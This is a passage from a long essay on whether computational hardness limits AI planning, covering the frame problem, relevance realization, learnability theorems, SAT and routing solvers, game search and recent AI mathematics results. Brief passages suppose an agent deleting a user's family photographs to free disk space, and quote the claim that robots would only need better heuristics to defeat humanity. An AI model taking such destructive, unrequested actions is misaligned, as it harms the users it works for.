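This view grew out of a technical difficulty that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic, and found that a program needs rules for what an action leaves unchanged as well as for what it changes. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) gives the example of a lamp. Under one rule, pressing the switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and under another, selling the lamp changes who owns it. Neither rule implies that the lamp still has the same owner after someone presses the switch, so the program needs a further rule for that. If each of 100 actions changed only a few of 1,000 facts, a programmer would have to write nearly 100,000 rules for what stays the same.

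Logicians dealt with this by having programs treat a fact as unchanged unless some rule implies otherwise. Classical planning programs use the same default, since each action lists only the facts it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version as "more-or-less solved".

Philosophers kept the name "frame problem" for a broader question, which is how an agent can act on what matters without first considering everything that doesn't. Lormand thinks this question and the original problem are only superficially related. Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader question in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but hasn't worked out that pulling out the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

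Its designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still dismissing thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes. A processor a thousand times as fast would let this robot dismiss a thousand times as many, but moving a wagon has endless true and useless consequences, so the robot needs a way to avoid considering most of them at all.

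### Fodor's argument that relevance depends on everything

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no simple filter could do this, because any belief can turn out to bear on any other. Bus drivers' pay is normally irrelevant to whether someone should take an umbrella, but it matters if a strike over pay means that person has to walk. How much weight a piece of evidence deserves also depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes. Fodor thought that computers, which apply rules to one small piece of information at a time, were badly suited to such judgements.

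Fodor also objected to the logicians' default assumption that most facts persist. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching on the refrigerator then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, which makes the default useless. Programmers would leave fridgeons out of a program because they already know which facts are worth recording, so the default works only after a person has judged what is relevant.

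*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) classifies Fodor's argument as a conjecture that deciding what is relevant may be intractable. Fodor never claimed that people always solve this problem exactly. People sometimes overlook relevant facts, such as a bus strike, so a machine could match them with a method that sometimes fails.

### Relevance realization

In 2012 John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, and two colleagues proposed studying how an agent keeps adjusting what it attends to, a process they called "relevance realization". They compared relevance to biological fitness. Just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment, no property makes a fact relevant in every situation. Biologists can still explain how natural selection produces fitness, and there might be a similar explanation of how agents come to notice the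 right things. In Vervaeke's account, an agent has opposing tendencies, such as to focus or spread its attention, and to use what it knows or explore, and it shifts effort between them as it learns what works.

A computer could in principle run such a process. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, reject that possibility, although Vervaeke is one of them. Their argument has four main premises:

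- Nobody can list in advance every feature of the world that might matter to a living thing.
- An algorithm can work only within a formal description of its problem that something outside it has supplied.
- Choosing that description can't itself be a formal search, because the search would need a description of the possible descriptions, and so on without end.
- Organisms nevertheless pick out what matters to them, from bacteria upwards, because they have goals of their own that come from having to keep themselves alive.

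Some proponents of this view conclude that relevance realization, the process of picking out what matters in a situation, is not an algorithm, and that machines never face the problem that organisms solve. They add that heuristics can't remove the problem, because recognising which heuristic suits a situation already requires a judgement of relevance.

A program may be able to respond to relevant features even if, as is plausible, nobody can list them in advance, because a fixed set of symbols can describe things that nobody foresaw. English writers needed no new letters to describe the aeroplane. Similarly, a language model with a fixed vocabulary of tokens can process a description of a situation that no programmer imagined.

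The premise that the description is supplied is true of a chess program, whose programmer writes in the board and the rules. Jaeger and colleagues extend it to machine learning, where the description may be indirect and implicit. On that broad reading, the premise seems to apply to organisms as well. Their own example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar with little flexibility and no awareness, following a habit shaped by trial and error over countless generations. Training also shapes a program's responses by trial and error. If the bacterium's habit counts as realising relevance, there must be a further reason why a trained response doesn't.

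The regress of descriptions can end the same way as the regress of deciding how to decide, with the agent responding at some level without deliberating. The regress therefore shows that an agent can't work out what is relevant by deliberation alone, but a program doesn't have to deliberate at every level either.

The remaining premise, about goals, would separate the bacterium from the program if it were true. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to a system that wants nothing, and that a system must be able to die to really want anything. But a doctor who is in no danger can tell which symptoms threaten a patient's life. So someone with nothing at stake can still identify a relevant fact, even if it is relevant only because of the interests of those who do have something at stake.

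Jaeger and colleagues turn to the biologist Robert Rosen for formal support. In a living cell, the parts that make other parts are themselves made by the cell, and Rosen held that no algorithm can fully capture a system with this circular organisation. His claim is disputed, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable expression with the circular structure he described. Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. This is only an analogy, and mathematicians have proved a great deal within incomplete systems.

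Jaeger and colleagues accept that a program can imitate relevance realization, though never completely. This concession is the part of their argument that matters most to the question of how well AI systems can plan, because a program that imitated relevance realization well enough would plan well. Their premises don't determine how far the imitation must fall short.

### A theorem about learning to behave like people

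van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that engineers still can't reproduce it by training programs on human behaviour. Like Fodor, they think the difficulty comes from how widely people draw on what they know. A chess player can wonder why an opponent left the room angrily, and later use the scene in a novel.

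Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to produce a program A, no larger than a set size, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance:

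Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, so random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success isn't negligible.

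The proof is a reduction from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to determine whether some small, fast program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, she could use it to solve this problem. She would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did after enough attempts, a perfect program almost certainly wouldn't exist. Since the problem is intractable, she can't have such a method. Like most hardness results, this one depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution,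 even by methods that use randomness.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but will behave unlike them in exponentially many situations. They add that engineers can't escape by building one capacity at a time, because efficiently made parts that also fitted together efficiently would add up to an efficient solution of the whole problem.

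### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues change what they mean by "data" partway through their argument. They introduce the data as samples of human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that works on any data an efficient process could generate, including the output of codes designed to look random. Human behaviour is far more regular. People playing chess make legal moves, for example. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that learns from people but fails on codes.

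To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct label", the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the pictures, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

van Rooij and colleagues had argued that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data. Guerzhoy points out that they made her task easier in that respect but harder in another, by requiring her to cope with every possible pattern. The theorem therefore sets no minimum difficulty for learning from people.

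A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people do this with pen and paper. Learning becomes much easier if the examples include their written working. Without the working and the secret key, a learner's failure is unsurprising and has little to do with human thought.

This objection is convincing. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every pattern, which is a worst-case result like those for planning. To reach their conclusion, they would also need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is an easy case, and thinks a proof either way would require a precise definition of "human-like".

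Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The exchange has not gone much further. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest present the theorem as established and predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. They do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

In the 2026 paper on scepticism, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if physical processes can't feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, and P differs from NP, then our own existence was an extraordinary stroke of luck. This argument is weaker than the original reply because evolution had to solve only one problem, not a whole family. But engineers also have to solve only one, which is another reason not to read the theorem as a forecast.

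Even a correct version of the theorem would limit how closely AI systems can resemble people, not necessarily how well they plan. Chess programs, for example, win with moves that no person would choose.

### Whether language models pick out what matters

The standard language model design meets part of Fodor's objection. As the model processes a text, it compares each token with every earlier one and gives some of them more weight, so any part of the text can affect how it treats any later part. For 100,000 tokens this takes about five billion comparisons, repeated many times, which is still far less work than examining every combination of tokens. The model also doesn't search through what it learned in training one fact at a time, because that knowledge is stored in the numbers that turn its input into output. The design doesn't guarantee that the model gives weight to the right things,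 which depends on its training.

Research mathematics is a demanding test of judging relevance, because nobody can say beforehand which known results will help with an open problem. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes an agent that worked on a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The agent brainstormed approaches, carried them out and reviewed the results. It had no web access, and OpenAI had released the underlying model nearly a month before announcing the first disproof. All eight trials produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, using about 107,000 reasoning tokens on average, and the proofs differed from one another.

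The agent therefore found relevant ideas without examining all of mathematics. A defender of Jaeger and colleagues could correctly reply that a conjecture is a well-defined problem supplied by someone else. But that reply concedes that the agent could find what was relevant once it had a clear question, and Fodor argued that relevance is hard to judge even then.

Evidence from less well-defined problems is more mixed. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* reports that several 2025 models scored 81.2 percent on simple medical ethics cases and 52.3 percent on complex ones. The best current models are much more capable. Doctors' diagnoses also become less accurate as cases get more complicated, so a decline alone doesn't show a problem specific to machines.

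van Rooij and colleagues have a general answer to impressive results, which is that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. One case supports them. The Brighter Side News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes a test of Centaur, a language model that its developers had trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. When researchers replaced the instructions for a task with an order always to choose the letter J, Centaur went on predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned to rely on other patterns in the text and to ignore the one sentence that mattered most.

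But this answer risks making the theory impossible to refute, if its defenders count every failure as confirmation and dismiss every success because the test was too easy. They would make a stronger case by naming in advance a kind of task on which larger and better-trained models won't improve.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of theory and experiments, treats large models as learned approximations to an ideal predictor and warns that they are sensitive to differences between their training data and later inputs. If that is right, computation does help with relevance, because more training on more varied material teaches a model what tends to matter. Its judgement should be least reliable in situations unlike anything in its training data, and it may not be able to recognise such situations.

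### Given, derived and self-chosen goals

What is relevant also depends on the goal, and an AI agent can have three kinds of goals. A given goal, such as making a website load faster, comes from a user or designer. A derived goal, such as finding out which images are slowing the site down, is one the agent sets itself as a means to a given goal. A self-chosen goal is one the agent would pursue without any instruction. Jaeger and colleagues' argument is about self-chosen goals, but most practical work needs only given and derived ones.

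An agent's goal determines much of what is relevant. According to *From Language to Action (2025)*, a review of language-model agents, the stated objective guides an agent in breaking a complex task into parts. An agent trying to speed up a website has little reason to think about the company's pension scheme.

The goal rarely settles everything, though. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence (2025)* points out that people's instructions often leave things unsaid, and that agents without the necessary common sense can misread them and act wrongly. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. Deleting the family photographs would achieve the stated goal, and the user never thought to forbid it. Like Dennett's robot, the agent has to notice the one side effect that matters. Common sense is enough to rule out deleting the photographs, but not to determine whether the user still wants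 a folder of old drafts. More thought won't settle that either, so the agent would do better to ask.

People's goals aren't always fixed before they consider the means. *On the construction of artificial general intelligence* proposes that people construct goals and means together, as when someone with leftover timber decides to build a shelf. If so, an agent that only looks for ways to reach a stated goal would miss some opportunities that a person would notice.

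Researchers have only begun to study what AI agents do without a stated goal. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone? (2025)* describes agents that ran in a continuous loop with no task. They could store notes, send messages to an operator and read their own earlier output, but could not otherwise act on the outside world. Across 18 runs with six models, the agents' behaviour fell into three patterns. Some organised projects for themselves over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking, and others wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model, and some models showed the same one in every run.

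Anthropic reported something similar in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's safety tests. When two copies of the model talked with no set task, nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and commonly moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes.

So these models do not stop when nobody gives them a goal, as a chess program would without a game to play. It is much less clear that they choose goals in Jaeger and colleagues' sense. An invitation to do anything is still a prompt, and a model may respond as the characters in its training texts would. Feeding an agent its own output can also turn a slight initial leaning into a fixed theme. An agent that can only write notes and messages has little to explore except its own notes, and the same model with a web browser and a budget might spend its time quite differently.

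## The view that the limits leave room for far better planning than ours

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that finds the best plan every time. A planner could fall well short of that and still plan far better than any person or organisation does today. Many AI researchers think this is likely, and some writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have argued for it. They accept that computation limits every agent but doubt that these limits will often determine what a powerful planner can achieve.

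### Doing better than rivals

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern disputes every step of the pessimistic argument. The argument is that most useful tasks are computationally hard, so even the best agent can handle only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and that these bring only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run.

The first step relies on theorems about methods that must find the exact best answer in every case. A planner can often settle for a near-best answer, accept a small chance of error, or use a method that works only on the kind of case it meets. It can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that navigates badly does well by following lines someone has marked on the floor. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than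 the ones evolution gave us, not an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems.

The later steps depend on the assumption that small advantages stay small. Gwern's counterexample is a five-game chess match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak and Komodo, a leading program of 2016. Their ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 percent in a single game. If there were no draws, it would then win about 99.8 percent of matches. A much smaller advantage also adds up, though more slowly. A player who wins 55 percent of games wins only 59 percent of five-game matches, but 84 percent of 101-game matches and 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches. Advantages add up this way only over many separate contests, so an agent that faces one large, irreversible decision benefits from its advantage only once.

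The LessWrong post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* makes the opposing case. It argues that problems such as finding a meeting time for a dozen people, seating wedding guests, packing a suitcase and planning a round of errands will stay hard however intelligent AI becomes. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, adds that computational hardness is a better guide than intelligence to what AI can do, because only hardness has an exact definition.

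Several of the post's examples are too small to support its argument. Eight errands can be done in 40,320 orders, and a phone can check them all in an instant. Fifteen errands have 1.3 trillion orders, but dynamic programming finds the shortest route in about seven million steps. The post is more convincing about a college timetable, in which hundreds of courses may conflict.

One commenter replied that a language model only has to recognise such a problem and pass it to specialised software, and that a slightly suboptimal way of packing a suitcase is good enough. The post's author mostly agreed with Gwern and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

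Another LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. A commenter asked whether the combinatorial explosion might still be a soft limit. The author answered that designing a modern processor by trying out designs would run into the same explosion, yet people design processors. The example shows that a task can be feasible despite a huge number of options, but not how often the options can be narrowed down. That depends on how hard real cases are, how close quick methods come to the best answer, and how much extra computing helps.

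### Why ordinary cases are often easy

The best evidence about real cases comes from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for a way to meet a long list of yes-or-no conditions. Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet companies now routinely solve large instances of it, for example to check hardware designs.

Suppose an organisation gives a solver the rules for choosing among thirty projects, and one rule requires at least one of projects A, B and C. If the solver has already ruled out A and B, it must accept C, which may force a decision on another project, and so on. One guess can settle dozens of decisions this way.

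When its guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver works out which of them were responsible. It might find that A and F can never go together, though no original rule forbids the pair. It adds this as a new rule and goes back to the guess that caused the contradiction. The new rule alone eliminates a quarter of the billion possible selections, and a solver may learn thousands of such rules.

Solvers can also make plans. A programmer picks a maximum number of steps and creates one yes-or-no variable for each fact and each possible action at each step. Gwern cites a satellite-scheduling problem from the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen that has 5,185 facts and 989,250 possible actions, which gives nearly 20 million variables over twenty steps. Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to translate the problem into this form, and never had to undo a guess. Classical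 planning is PSPACE-complete, but this large case was easy. The method requires the plan to be short enough to write out.

Random problems are harder than practical problems of the same size. When each condition involves three variables chosen at random, the difficulty depends on the number of conditions per variable. If there are few conditions, the solver soon finds one of many solutions, and if there are many, it quickly reaches contradictions. The hardest problems lie in between, at about 4.26 conditions per variable, where *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) shows that the solver makes the most guesses. According to *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), no heuristic works well there, so the solver has to search exhaustively. Solvers often handle practical problems with millions of variables, but *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied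 Constraints* (2025) found that even the best have trouble with much smaller random problems in this range.

Industrial problems presumably have some structure that random ones lack. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables in industrial problems form clusters with relatively few links between them. Clustering can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that problems with strong clusters are still NP-hard. They concluded that the easy industrial problems may have some further structure. Without a full explanation, nobody can say in advance which new problems will be easy.

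Small problems can also be very hard if someone designs them to be. Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026), in *Hard Instances on Demand*, had a program repeatedly adjust the details of a problem to find versions that slowed a solver down. The only feedback the program needed was the solver's running time. Some of the resulting 20-city tours took several times longer to solve than the hardest classic test map they measured, which has 229 cities. One problem of scheduling ten jobs on five machines took 238.6 seconds to solve, compared with 4.5 seconds for the hardest of 100,000 random ones.

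These times include proving that the answer is the best possible, which a planner may not need. They also depend on the solver. Dynamic programming can solve any 20-city tour in about 420 million steps, which takes a computer a few seconds. But changing solvers doesn't always help. Fravel and colleagues designed one of their schedules to slow down a particular solver, and a second solver also failed to finish it within a minute. Delivery rounds aren't designed to be hard, but an opponent who wanted to delay an automated planner might be able to create a similarly hard problem.

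### Near-best answers and the tour of Sweden

The 24,978-stop tour of Sweden, described earlier, shows how much less work it takes to find an excellent plan than to prove that a plan is the best. According to the solvers' log, University of Waterloo's *SW24978*, they created the problem in July 2001 and in less than a month had a tour only 0.01 percent longer than the shortest possible one, or about 7 kilometres in 72,500. Finding that tour took the equivalent of about five and a half days on a single 500-megahertz computer, while the proof took 85 years of computing on a faster computer.

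To prove that a tour is the shortest, the solvers had to show that every other tour is at least as long. They began by relaxing the rules so that a route could use, say, half of one road and half of another. A computer can find the shortest such route efficiently, and no real tour can be shorter. They then added rules that all real tours obey but the fractional route broke, which raised the lower limit on a tour's length. When new rules no longer raised the limit much, they split the tours into those that use a certain road and those that don't, and repeated the process for each group.

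The first stage showed that no tour could be more than 0.0241 percent shorter than the best one they had by then. A search tree of 2,965 subproblems reduced that margin to 0.0081 percent in June 2003. Eliminating the rest took three more runs, the last of which needed 167,263 subproblems and finished in January 2004. The solvers then spent until May checking it.

A larger tour followed the same pattern. In December 2024, Keld Helsgaun received a map of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he found a tour within 0.09 percent of the optimum in an hour and the optimal tour the next day. Proving it optimal took about two more months and the equivalent of 44 years of computation on one processor core. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had come within 0.0474 percent of the optimum for a tour of 1.9 million places around the world.

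These results are far better than the theoretical guarantees. A method from the 1970s guarantees a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Helsgaun's method has no comparable guarantee, but it usually gets within a small fraction of 1 percent. After a tour is found, comparing it with the lower limit for that map shows the most by which it could exceed the shortest. Eurasia Review recommends that buyers of routing software ask for this figure, so that a dispatcher can tell how much improvement might remain.

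The LessWrong post on NP-hard problems warns that raising the standard for "good enough" can multiply the work, as it did for the Swedish tour. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the value of the last small improvement. Saving seven kilometres on a tour of Sweden is worth very little. But Gwern notes that profit margins in shipping are only a few percent, so a company that could remove a remaining inefficiency of 1 or 2 percent would have a major advantage.

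Tours are also unusually easy to improve one part at a time. A program can fix an inefficient stretch of the route near Malmö without changing the route near Kiruna. If every project in a plan affects many others, one change can make the rest of the plan worse, and the theorem by Manurangsi described earlier rules out a guarantee of reaching any fixed fraction of the best result. A planner might still do well on such problems in practice, but the Swedish tour is weak evidence that it would.

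### Learning what to consider

A program that chooses moves in a game can ignore most of the possibilities, sometimes without choosing a worse move. Alpha-beta search, which chess programs have used since the 1950s and 1960s, does this. Suppose a player knows that move A leads to at least a draw, and then finds that the opponent could answer move B by taking the player's queen and winning the game. The player can ignore the other replies to B, because this one already makes B worse than A.

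If the program always examines the best move first, a search ten steps deep with 35 options at each step has to evaluate about 105 million final positions instead of 2.8 quadrillion, and it still chooses a move of exactly the same value. This is equivalent to reducing the branching factor from 35 to its square root, about 6. A million times more computing then adds nearly eight steps to the search, instead of the four calculated earlier for a program that examines everything.

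But the program can't examine the best move first without a good estimate of which move that is. Learning can provide this estimate. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and the search concentrates on the promising moves. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second.

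Unlike alpha-beta search, this kind of pruning can lose the best move. Suppose a network narrows 35 moves to 3 at each step. Ten steps then give 59,049 lines of play, which is about 50 billion times fewer than without pruning and few enough to examine in full. If the right move is among the three 99 percent of the time, the right line survives all ten steps about 90 percent of the time.

In 2024, Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play chess without searching ahead. It learned from positions in ten million games, using Stockfish's evaluations of the moves, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Stockfish had done most of the computation earlier, when it evaluated the training positions, and the network could reuse that computation in every game.

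Learned judgement can also fail in unfamiliar situations, even when it is much better than people's in ordinary ones. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by steering them into an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Amateurs could easily beat the new program, and they could also learn to use its trick against KataGo.

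### What more computing buys

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much more computing improved programs that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search during a game. Over much of the range he tested, a program with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the games.

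This means each doubling of computing doubles the odds of winning. If the pattern continued for ten doublings, a program with 1,024 times as much computing as its opponent would win 99.9 percent of its games. The pattern has to stop once both players are close to perfect, and Jones used small boards, on which programs can reach perfect play.

Language models also do better when they write more reasoning tokens. The LessWrong post on NP-hard problems objects that graphs of this improvement put computing on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount, so a user soon runs out of money. As an invented example, if each doubling of computing added three percentage points to a model's test score, going from 50 to 80 percent would take ten doublings, and a question that used to cost $1 to answer would cost $1,024.

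Both sides can use logarithmic returns to support their view. An agent that earns a fixed amount for each correct answer should stop after doubling its spending a few times, because the next doubling costs as much as all the previous spending together and brings only the same small gain. But an agent competing for a single large prize may find ten doublings worth the money, because returns that limit how well it performs don't necessarily limit how often it beats a rival that spends less.

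Better methods can also do what would otherwise take more computing. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new satisfiability solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. The table shows how many of 200 test problems the best solver in each group solved, given 15 minutes per problem.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
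| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

Twenty years of better software helped at least as much as twenty years of better hardware, and the two together helped far more than either alone. This result may not hold for other sets of problems. The mathematicians who solved the Swedish tour expected further progress to depend much more on algorithms than on hardware. If AI systems become good at inventing algorithms, anyone who extrapolates from today's methods will underestimate how well those systems can plan.

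### Large teams of agents

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in finite time. The agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company allocated its computing as the work went on.

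OpenAI first assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours then solved an easier version, in which the fluid has no viscosity and is subject to no outside force. OpenAI concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. It also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

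The agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, their combined work would equal about a hundred years for one agent. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the computing cost an estimated several million dollars.

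People had narrowed the agents' search. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. OpenAI's staff also chose the problems and decided when to move the agents. The staff started after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which was itself a reason to think a search might succeed.

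OpenAI's next release used far less computing for each result. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that most came from a single prompt that told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took ChatGPT Pro roughly three hours of thinking on average. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, about as much as each of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents wrote.

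The success rate was about 9 percent. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems the model tried. Another 27 percent settled special cases. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model spent about 32 hours of thinking for each result, which is still very little for problems that specialists had worked on for years. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model usually had to find a general argument instead of a single object with the right properties.

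Three hours wasn't enough for everything. Aaronson points out that the list contained no proof that P differs from NP, and he suspects that one was attempted. The release also included a major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers. That result didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours.

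These results show that a modest amount of search can be enough when a model has good judgement about what to try. They are less informative about the value of large teams. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of times as many tokens as an average October result, but the problem was also harder. To measure what the extra agents contributed, OpenAI would have to run teams of different sizes on the same problems.

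### Whether the answers can be checked

A sceptic can reply that mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes a process in which people choose problems with verifiable answers, models search for solutions, and proof software checks what they find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a test of AI mathematics, includes open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution.

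Checking makes repeated attempts much more valuable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, a hundred attempts produce at least one correct answer 63 percent of the time, and five hundred do so 99 percent of the time. An agent with a reliable checker can find a correct answer when there is one. An agent that can't tell good answers from bad ones has a 1 percent chance of picking a correct one, however many attempts it makes. It could choose the most common answer, but this helps only if correct answers agree with one another more often than wrong ones do.

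The October release gives some idea of how useful checking is. According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, and Zvi reports that none of them had a Lean proof. Aaronson says the withdrawn result on the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, contained a sign error.

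The sceptic's reply applies to some kinds of planning more than others. A program can measure the length of a delivery route, or check a timetable for clashes, far more easily than it can find a good route or timetable. It can also compare two routes and keep the better one, which is enough for a search to improve. Software engineers can run tests on a proposed design. For tasks like these, large numbers of agents should help for much the same reason as in mathematics, as long as the measure reflects what people want.

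A company choosing its strategy for the next ten years has no such test. It can simulate each proposal, but the simulation will be only as good as its assumptions about customers and competitors. Ten thousand agents could each propose a different strategy and argue for it in detail, and the company would still have to judge which arguments to believe.

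## Whether AI systems' planning breaks down as tasks grow longer

An agent can fail at a long task even when a computer can check the result, because the agent has to make many decisions in a row without a fatal mistake. In 2025 some researchers argued that language models' planning collapses once a task passes a certain size, while others attributed the collapse to the tests. Newer models have done far better on puzzles and on real work. They still succeed less often on longer tasks, but length accounts for only part of the difference.

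### The bounds inside a language-model agent

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last before it has to write something down. Reasoning tokens relax this limit because the model can write an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

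Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simple task to compare models that answer immediately with models that reason first. They gave each model a table assigning numbers to words, then a list of words, and asked for the sum of the corresponding numbers. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason first, could add more than a hundred.

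*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that a model's architecture alone limits its reasoning to a fixed number of steps, between 19 and 31 in twelve models, and that no training can raise this limit. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-R1's hundred additions, or with the much longer plans other models have produced, if the limit applies to whole tasks. It is more plausible as a limit on what a model can do before it writes anything down.

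An agent also has a limited budget of reasoning tokens, often tens of thousands per answer, and a limited context window. Viriyasuthee (2026) proves in *Computability of Agentic Systems* that a model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states that moves between them as it reads its input. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the text in the window determines that token, and the window can hold only finitely many different texts. A finite-state machine can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because the number of open brackets may exceed the largest number it can record.

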